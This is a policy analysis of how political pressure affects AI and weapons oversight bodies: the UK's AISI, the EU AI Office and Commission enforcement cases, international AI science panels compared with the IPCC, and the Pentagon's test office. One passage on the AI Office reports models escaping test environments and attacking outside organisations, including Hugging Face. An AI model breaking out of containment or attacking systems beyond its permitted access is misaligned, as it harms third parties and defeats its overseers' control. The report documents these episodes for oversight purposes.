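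It was remarkable for a government body to publish this seven weeks after British ministers had negotiated with Washington over access. In September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's warning with that position. AISI was evidently willing to publicly contradict the American government's view of the risk, at least when Britain's prime minister asked it to.

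### What AISI can afford to publish

These cases suggest that AISI takes little risk in reporting that an American model is formidable at cyberattacks, because such a report also advertises American technology. Warnings about AI in general, which single out no company, and summaries of trends over two years also seem safe. AISI's August report is the best evidence that the institute can publish more awkward findings.

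AISI would face a harder test if it found that a model the White House had just approved for release was unsafe, or that a Chinese model had better safeguards than its American rivals. The first finding would embarrass the officials who now decide when British testers get access. Nobody has reported AISI withholding such a result, but the government refuses to say which models AISI is testing, so a missing report would be almost impossible to notice.

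The clearest case of reticence so far concerns access itself. De Zoete told MPs that AISI still had "trusted relationships" with developers and cited Astra as proof. British officials stressed how closely they worked with Washington. Even after the October announcement, Narayan would not say plainly that AISI had lost access to anything, though he conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". This tact may have helped restore access, but it also meant the public learned from anonymous sources that a foreign government had interrupted the work of Britain's main AI testing body.

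AISI is due to publish proposals for international AI standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks of their models. Trump rejects such international rules, and most of the developers are American.

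## The European Commission as AI regulator and trade negotiator

The European Union's AI regulator, the AI Office, has the legal powers that Britain's AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (those that people can use for many tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) and restrict access to them. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Officials who want to fine an American AI company therefore have colleagues trying to keep American tariffs down.

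### Who has to be independent

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most other AI systems. *Art. 70 AI Act Designation of national competent authorities* requires the national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to avoid any action incompatible with their duties.

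The Act does not require this of the AI Office. It defines the office as a function of the Commission, and according to a note to the published text of *Article 90*, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so there is legally no separate regulator to protect. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government but also require them to decide collectively, so the trade commissioner has a say in the other commissioners' decisions.

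The AI Office's remit is also growing beyond models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. That seems to include Grok, which is built into Elon Musk's social network X. If so, a politically awkward product is overseen by an office that has no guarantee of independence.

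### The scientific panel

The main source of outside pressure on the AI Office is a panel of 60 independent experts that the Commission recruited under Article 68 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel's members alert the office to systemic risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate models. They include the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

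The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to come under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, part of the Commission's rules for the panel, requires a simple majority of members, so an expert who wants to issue an alert has to persuade at least 30 others. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert. It can demand information, evaluate the model or order the developer to act, but *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) also allows it to close the alert without acting.

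An alert therefore makes it harder for the Commission to claim that nobody warned it, but the Commission can still decide not to investigate. The two-week limit applies only to that decision. An inquiry that starts promptly can still take years, and the reported interference in the Commission's other technology cases came at the end.

### The Google fine of September 2025

The clearest example comes from competition law, which the Commission has enforced for decades while also running trade policy. In 2021 its investigators began examining Google's advertising business. Google supplied tools to the publishers who sell advertising space and to the advertisers who buy it, and ran the exchange between them. The investigators suspected that Google favoured its own exchange.

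Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, planned to announce a fine against Google on Monday 1 September 2025, and Google learned of it the Friday before. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*, by Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025), reported that Monday that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had opposed the decision and moved to suspend it hours before it was due to be announced. They called this "highly irregular".

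Their sources were unnamed, but other news organisations reported much the same. Three people told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that the Commission was waiting to fine Google until the United States cut tariffs on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, as it had promised under the trade deal of 27 July. Bloomberg's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reported that senior figures outside the competition team were worried about the timing and severity of the decision.

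Crofts and his colleagues wrote that Gail Slater, who ran antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, had emailed her counterpart in Brussels to suggest a delay. Her suggestion was less hostile than it first appears, because her department was suing Google over similar conduct and she reportedly wanted to keep the advertising cases separate from the trade talks.

The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened to cancel the fine. According to Stieffatre, in *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*, it said that the investigation was "still ongoing", that "no decision has been taken", and that every commissioner has a say in such matters. It also rejected the claim that the Justice Department had been involved. Most of this is compatible with the reports, since there would be no decision yet if Šefčovič had held up the fine before the commissioners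 adopted it. Šefčovič did not dispute that he had stepped in, and on 3 September he described the use of internal procedures as "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*).

The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, "at the second attempt" (Crofts and Hirst, 2025, *Google fined EUR2.95 billion as EU adtech probe overcomes hiccup*). Publicity may have shortened the delay, because one of Reuters' sources had expected it to last up to a month.

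The four-day delay did little harm in a case that had taken four years. However, the Commission announces its finding that a company broke the law together with the fine, so a commissioner who holds up the fine also holds up the finding. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, called the delay an alarming precedent. A defender could argue that commissioners are supposed to weigh the EU's interests together, and that a badly timed announcement would have hurt car workers. The Commission never made this argument in public, and although it is a fair argument about when to impose a fine, it has no bearing on whether Google broke the law.

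### The long case against X

The Commission took much longer over X, though the evidence of political delay is weaker. It opened its investigation in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In 2024 it reached the preliminary view that X had broken the rules on deceptive design, transparency and access to data, partly because of the blue ticks X gives to "verified" accounts.

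Three officials told the Financial Times in July 2025 that the Commission would miss its target of finishing its investigation of X before the summer break, and would probably decide once the trade talks were clearer. "It's all tied up," one said (*Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks*, The Irish Times, 2025). Donald Trump had just threatened tariffs of 30% from 1 August. The Commission said its enforcement was independent of the negotiations.

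Newman (2025), in *EU’s X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*, offered a more innocent explanation, that officials were being careful about procedure in their first major case under the law. The Commission later said it had wanted to get the case legally and technically right. The dates lend this some support, because the Commission fined X on 5 December, more than four months after the trade deal of 27 July. If it had been waiting only for the deal, it would have had little reason to wait that long. But the Google episode suggests that the Commission still feared American reprisals after the deal.

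It is hard to establish whether the Commission has delayed a decision under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because the act sets no clear deadline after which a decision is late. The Digital Markets Act does have clear deadlines, and the Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under it in April 2025, after Trump had announced new tariffs.

The €120 million fine was smaller than many had expected, since the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. But The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk's X €120m for transparency violations* (2025) gives a forecast of about €2 billion for X's revenue that year, 6% of which is €120 million. The fine looks lenient mainly if the Commission could have counted Musk's other wealth, which an official said it had considered doing.

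American pressure continued in public. Vice-President JD Vance attacked the investigation the day before the fine. Five days after it, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the July deal had promised American technology companies fair treatment, according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted an investigation under Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

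In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the fine at the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported the Commission's answer that it was enforcing its laws "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". A court application is the easiest of these forms of pressure to justify, because judges decide the outcome and the Commission can respond publicly.

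### The inquiry into Grok

The Commission also has an undecided case about Grok, an AI product. European lawmakers and the Polish government asked for an investigation in July 2025, after Grok produced anti-Semitic posts. The Commission opened one on 26 January 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, some of which showed children. The inquiry covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

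More than ten months later, the Commission had still not reached a decision. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that this should be one of the easier cases, because nobody seriously disputes that sexual images of children are illegal. She found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and in one of them had classed the spread of such images as a "low risk item". But she also suggests an ordinary reason for the delay, which is that Grok comes in three variants and the Commission has to establish how each relates to X before it can hold the platform responsible.

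Ten months is short compared with the two years of the first X case, and no official has told reporters that trade considerations are delaying this one. The Commission's wider record gives some reason for suspicion but doesn't prove much. By December 2026 it had issued preliminary findings in 20 DSA cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined the Chinese retailers AliExpress and Temu €550 million and €200 million. X, the only American company of the three, received the smallest fine, but the companies' offences and revenues differed. The Commission responds to complaints about its pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court.

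### The Omnibus

The EU's legislators caused a different kind of delay in 2026 when they passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. Makers of software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, for example, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new deadline is 2 August 2028.

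The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were not ready. It probably had other motives too, because it also wanted to reduce burdens on business, and a delay suited both American companies and the Commission as a trade negotiator.

Even so, the postponement was lawful and open to challenge. The Commission published a proposal with reasons, the European Parliament and the member states' governments could amend or reject it, and the new dates are public. The postponement changed what companies must do in future. Withholding a finding that a company has already broken the law is different, because the duty still exists and officials have declined to say that the company failed to meet it. The delay to the Google fine was of this second kind, but it lasted only four days.

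The Omnibus does delay some oversight, because no authority can find a company in breach of the postponed duties until the new dates. Faults in a recruitment system may therefore go unexamined for another 16 months. But the Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, while the inquiry into Grok was still open.

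### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how models are monitored after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

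In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic admitted that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Virkkunen called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The AI Office then followed the experts' advice and questioned both companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The published accounts call this advice and don't mention a qualified alert, so the panel may not yet have used that formal procedure.

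Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale, and these models were being tested. A Commission official said the rules do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* cites Article 55 as another possible basis, because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. A court may have to decide, so the Commission has good reason to prepare carefully, though this would also be a respectable excuse if it wanted to delay for the sake of trade.

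Both companies had replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

By then, the AI Office had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model or published a finding against one. There is also no report that it has reached a finding and withheld it, which is unsurprising after only four months of inquiries. But the Commission has not named the companies that received its August requests, so outsiders would struggle to notice if it quietly dropped one of those inquiries.

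## International scientific reports on AI and the governments that review them

Yoshua Bengio, who advises the EU's AI Office, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Both summarise published evidence on AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done for global warming since 1990. Governments set up all three but kept different powers over the text. They can comment on the Safety Report, have no formal part in drafting the UN panel's reports, and approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

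### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 asked for the Safety Report, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he decides the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say on wording. Each participating government nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice to comment on drafts. If the members can't agree, Bengio decides, and anyone who still objects can have a differing view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

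British ministers said in a press release that the rules drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC, but the rules leave out government approval. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore argue against it but can't remove it. But outsiders can't follow those arguments, because the rules don't require anyone to publish the panel's comments.

Britain has more influence than the other governments because the report's secretariat is based in AISI. The secretariat advises Bengio on whom to appoint, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Its staff presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with the rest of AISI in July 2026. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat only until the report has a long-term international home. There is no sign that Britain has used this position to change a finding, but an official who wanted softer wording could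 easily ask the secretariat for it.

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States backed the first edition, which named its Commerce Department, but not the second. Bengio confirmed this, and said that American officials had commented on earlier versions before declining to sign the final one. The size of the advisory panel is consistent with his account. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of members from July 2025, covers 30 countries, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits 29 with nominating someone. (Australia's seat was also empty that July, so the missing country is not certain to be the United States.)

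The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. The decision may have had little to do with the report's contents, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. But the report had concluded that methods of managing AI's risks, though improving, were still inadequate, which was awkward for a government that opposed new rules.

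Whatever the reason, the US refusal to sign seems to have had no other effect on the report itself. The writers kept control of the text and published it in time for a summit in Delhi. But without the signature, an American official who wants to ignore the report can treat it as other countries' opinion.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Some earlier proposals would have given governments a larger role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a version with a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would have met twice a year to give the panel input. The Plenary would also have elected the ten government nominees on the committee that appointed the experts. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil-society group, warned in June against leaving the selection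 entirely to states.

Under the resolution that passed, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The resolution contains neither the plenary nor the committee.

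More than 2,600 people applied to join the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also said that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection had not been transparent, according to an Associated Press story carried by The Republic.

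Her first complaint is weak, because the panel has no authority over anyone and can't even recommend policies. Her complaint about transparency is stronger. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel lists the selection criteria but doesn't explain how reviewers chose 40 people from 2,600 applicants. Still, two Americans are on the panel, the most the resolution allows, and China also has two.

Ukraine objected specifically to the expert nominated by Russia, who, its delegate said, had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without opposing the other 39, and it abstained. All the members have since promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The promise gives members grounds to refuse instructions, but outsiders cannot easily check whether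 a government has given any.

### Who controls the UN panel's text

The resolution gives governments no right to see drafts. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, runs the secretariat. The United Nations says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. Governments can question the co-chairs up to twice a year at meetings of the full Assembly.

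Governments have more influence over whether the panel survives. The resolution lets the Assembly decide on the panel's future during a review of the UN's digital policy due in 2027. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next annual report is for a meeting in New York that May. Its members will therefore be writing about how governments handle AI in the same year that those governments may decide whether to keep the panel. Funding is another possible source of pressure, because the resolution requires the secretariat to work within existing resources and encourages voluntary donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, have contributed so far.

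### The exclusion of military AI

Governments also restricted what the panel may study. In a June 2025 draft, negotiators wrote only that the resolution itself "focuses on" the non-military domain (United Nations, 2025). In a later draft, from 17 July, they extended the restriction to the panel's activities (United Nations, 2025), and the Assembly adopted that wording. The drafts don't show who asked for the change.

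The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) left out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It also treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technology in the military domain as outside the panel's mandate. The panel could therefore discuss whether AI might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it might help a government's weapons programme do the same. The boundary is harder to draw in cybersecurity, where the same model can find software flaws for a criminal, a company or an army.

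This is a fairly mild scope restriction. Governments put it in a public resolution, it applies to every country's armed forces, and the panel told its readers what was missing. The resolution gives no reason for the restriction and sets no end date. Two plausible reasons are that governments already discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks and that few of them want independent scientists assessing their weapons.

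### The panel's first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report in July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It wrote that there were no reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that most countries lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models. It attributed 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China.

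Some of the panel's findings were unwelcome to governments in general. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, codes and voluntary commitments, and found that their effectiveness was rarely measured. It said governance risked "becoming symbolic". Governments might well have removed that phrase if the summary had needed approval from all of them.

UN officials welcomed the report. Secretary-General António Guterres said the lesson for governments was "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Gill told UN News (2026) that the unequal effects of AI were now "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Verified" is an overstatement, because the panel reviewed other people's research and checked none of it by experiment.

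The sharpest criticism came within days, from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They objected that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. They also found it unclear whether governments could filter the text, but stressed that they had no evidence of capture. Dignum was not opposed to the idea of a panel, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

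Their best point is that the panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member is expected to endorse every point. A reader can't tell which points divided the panel, or whether the Russian, Chinese and American members split along national lines. In February Britain's delegate urged the members to publish rules for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. Five months later Tucker and his colleagues were still asking for them. Without such rules, it is hard to show that the panel left out a finding for scientific reasons.

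They argued, less persuasively, that the panel had put advanced models and catastrophic risks ahead of everyday harms and inequality, in line with the interests of its most prominent members. But at least three of the report's eight main findings concern the concentration of AI or unequal access to it. The panel also discussed harms from less advanced systems, such as a translation system that told Tigrinya speakers they had received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics.

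Bengio leads both the UN panel and the group behind the Safety Report, and the panel cites the report several times, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC gives governments much more control, though not over every page. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by governments chooses the authors from among them. Outside experts and governments comment on drafts of the full report, which can run to well over a thousand pages. The authors also write a short Summary for Policymakers, and government delegates then meet behind closed doors for several days to agree on each sentence by consensus.

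The authors attend this meeting and can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, which makes it difficult for a government to insert a false statement. Deleting a statement is easier because leaving it out of the summary doesn't contradict the chapters.

Government review can keep findings out of a report's summary, as it did at a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. Delegates were considering the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigation, or ways of reducing emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions had grown quickly in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Governments were then preparing to negotiate what became the 2015 Paris Agreement, and the older climate treaty placed most obligations on a fixed list of developed countries. The figures implied that this list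 was out of date. Several developing countries objected, and the figures were removed from the summary.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter to the report's co-chairs that delegates had removed almost three-quarters of the summary's text on his subject. He said any wording that made even one government uncomfortable had to go, and suggested renaming the document the "Summary *by* Policymakers". He didn't blame the delegates, who were doing what their governments had sent them to do.

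Navroz Dubash and two colleagues, who also helped write the report, thought the objectors had a point. They argued that grouping countries by income was a choice with political consequences, and that other groupings of the same data would have suggested different conclusions about who should act. This is a good reason to show several groupings, but a weaker one for showing none, which is closer to what happened.

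The figures deleted from the summary remained in the full report, where anyone could read them. Deleting them was much less serious than suppressing a whole report, though it still mattered because few ministers read past the summary.

Defenders of line-by-line approval reply that it commits governments to the result. A delegate who has accepted a sentence about the causes of warming can't easily call it propaganda at the next negotiation. Defenders therefore consider the deletions worth accepting for a text that even oil exporters have endorsed. The argument has some merit, but approval doesn't guarantee later support. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally welcoming an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after their delegates had approved its summary.

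### A text that governments own or one they cannot edit

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | The chair, whom Britain commissioned | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A bureau elected by governments |
| Who sees drafts | Government nominees | Panel members; governments have no right to | Experts and governments |
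| Who can change the text | The chair | Panel members | Governments, within limits set by the authors |
| Who must approve it | The chair | The panel, by broad consensus | All governments, by consensus |

In 2026 the United States declined to sign the International AI Safety Report, as the report's rules allowed. Under the IPCC's rules, it could have objected to specific sentences in the summary and delayed it until they were changed. The resulting text would have been weaker, but the United States would have had to defend or disown something its own delegates had negotiated.

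For AI, a text that governments can't edit seems better, at least for now. The IPCC takes years to produce each report, while Bengio's team needed two interim updates between its first and second editions to keep up with new models. Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading models, so those two governments have the most to lose from unflattering findings, and a consensus rule would give each of them a veto.

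Before governments had settled the UN panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise. An advisory council could amend the report and approve the final version, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority, and dissenters could add notes. This would prevent any single government from deleting a finding, but a large majority still could, and most governments would have a reason to remove a sentence like the panel's remark about symbolic governance. Governments can also edit reports far less openly than they do at the IPCC, as they did with the UN's expert reports on North Korea.

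Control over a report's text does not prevent gaps in its evidence. Both AI assessments depend on what others have published. Tucker and his colleagues pointed out that the UN panel warns about developers testing their own models but then relies heavily on developers' results. Independent government tests would be the obvious alternative. But when a government does not publish its results, as the United States has done with CAISI's tests of American models, Bengio's reports will lack them too, without anyone asking him to remove them.

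## Testing military AI: the Pentagon's independent test office

The Pentagon's weapons testers have legal protections that CAISI and AISI lack. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs a small office that oversees tests of major weapons, including those that use AI. By law, the director has access to the armed services' test data and must report to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Even so, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office's civilian posts by about three-quarters in May 2025, and 25 years of its reports disappeared from the public web in July 2026.

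### Why Congress created the office

Operational testing checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat, a harder standard than meeting its technical specifications. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the Pentagon's test office to M16 malfunctions in combat and the embarrassment of the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Congress created the office in 1983. Three years later it added live-fire testing to the director's duties, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

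Section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, governs the office. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 10, §139*, the services must open their records and admit the director's observers to tests. The director must report to Congress by 31 January each year and must have enough staff and money to do the job. Under a related law, contractors' employees may not run operational tests of systems they worked on, and simulations alone don't count as operational testing.

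The office's weak point is staffing, because the defence secretary draws up its budget request. Section 139 requires a president to explain to Congress why they removed the director, but it doesn't require a secretary to explain removing most of the director's staff.

### How the office tests weapons that use AI

The services run most of the tests, and the office decides whether those tests are good enough. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes roughly the following process.

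1. The office puts a programme on its oversight list because it is expensive, important in combat, or of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon.
2. The programme's managers submit a test strategy and then detailed test plans, which the office approves or rejects.
3. After the tests, the office judges whether they were adequate.
4. It then judges whether the system is effective (able to complete its missions), suitable (reliable, safe and usable by its crew) and survivable (able to withstand attack, including cyberattack).
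5. It reports to Congress and the defence secretary.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the office approved 87 test plans. It rejected one plan and one strategy because the programmes had not set aside enough resources to check their computer models against reality.

Weapons that use AI go through the same process, with extra rules that the office itself wrote in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). An Army drone that picks out enemy vehicles on its own, for example, would have to find them in rain and under jamming to be effective. Its operators would have to understand what it is doing for it to be suitable, and it would have to resist hacking to be survivable.

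The annual report contains little about how well military AI works. None of its 87 programme entries has AI in its title. The office completed some work for a Senate committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but the report's summary gives only the title of that work. Otherwise, the report mostly discusses testers' need for more experts in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems, and for better simulated ranges for autonomous ones. The office lists immature software and weakness against cyberattack among the problems it commonly finds, and these are presumably at least as common in AI systems.

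### The restricted edition of 2022

The office had already kept some findings from the public under President Biden. In 2021 its acting head, Raymond O'Toole, decided to produce two versions of the next annual report, one for the public and one for Congress and the Pentagon. The second would be marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is not secret but whose distribution is restricted. O'Toole said he wanted to give Congress details "that shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands".

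Outsiders can judge this decision unusually well because Dan Grazier of POGO obtained the restricted version and published it. Military Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public* (2023) compares what the restricted and public versions said about the F-35 fighter. The public version disclosed that the aircraft had deficiencies requiring software changes, but omitted that these deficiencies affected communications, navigation, cybersecurity and targeting. It also omitted how many F-35s were ready to fly missions.

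The office had published such details in earlier years, although an enemy would want to know how many fighters are ready. The withheld details were also the ones most likely to embarrass the Pentagon and the manufacturer. This was a mild case because O'Toole gave a reason and Congress received everything. There is no report that a politician told him to withhold the details. Lawmakers of both parties still objected, and in January 2023 the Pentagon promised to return to a full public report.

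### The staff cut of May 2025

Hegseth's order of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

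The size of the cut depends on whether one counts staff or authorised posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the previous staff as 94, including 82 civilians, so the total fell by about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. The figure of 126 probably includes vacancies.

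Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million to run, according to CBS News, and paying fewer than a hundred civil servants can't account for most of that. Much of the saving must have come from contracts, including one with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied expertise and stored the office's test data.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials said that shrinking the office could get weapons to troops faster, but with less independent scrutiny. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced how much the office could oversee. Staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know, and lost access to the institute's test data for about two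 months. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

Hegseth's argument would be stronger if the Pentagon had published the review behind it. A year later, the Pentagon had offered Congress no analysis to justify the cut, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Congress had meanwhile directed the secretary by law to request enough money for the director's duties.

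### Golden Dome

Multiple unnamed sources gave another reason for the cut, saying that concern about the test office's plans for Golden Dome had partly driven Hegseth's decision, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile-defence system, which the Pentagon priced at $175 billion and others at more than $1 trillion. In a CNN story carried by the local station KION, several unnamed officials said that the office had put Golden Dome on its oversight list at the end of April 2025. Days later the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a part in the project.

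The Pentagon later confirmed that DOGE had taken part in the internal review, but the claim about motive rests on anonymous sources. DOGE was cutting offices across the government that spring and might have cut this one anyway. The officials also said that the law required the office to list a project of this size, so the office was not trying to provoke a dispute.

On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Warren that the oversight list contained 251 programmes. Two days later the test office posted a new list, dated 31 July, with 94 fewer, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The Pentagon's reply was therefore out of date when it sent it, though an official may have used the old list by mistake. Warren's office also pointed out that two of the missing programmes, a missile-warning system and a network of military satellites, could form part of Golden Dome.

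GAO's figures differ slightly, showing a fall from 265 programmes to 173. Its total may include classified programmes that the public lists leave out. Some programmes were removed because they had ended or merged, so not every removal meant that a weapon escaped scrutiny. The office removed others because it had decided that it no longer needed to oversee them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). These removals are the worrying ones, because an office that has just lost most of its staff has an obvious reason to decide that a programme needs no oversight.

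### The AI strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy on 9 January to make the armed forces "AI-first". Hegseth ordered that troops get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also launched seven projects, including one for AI agents that would help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

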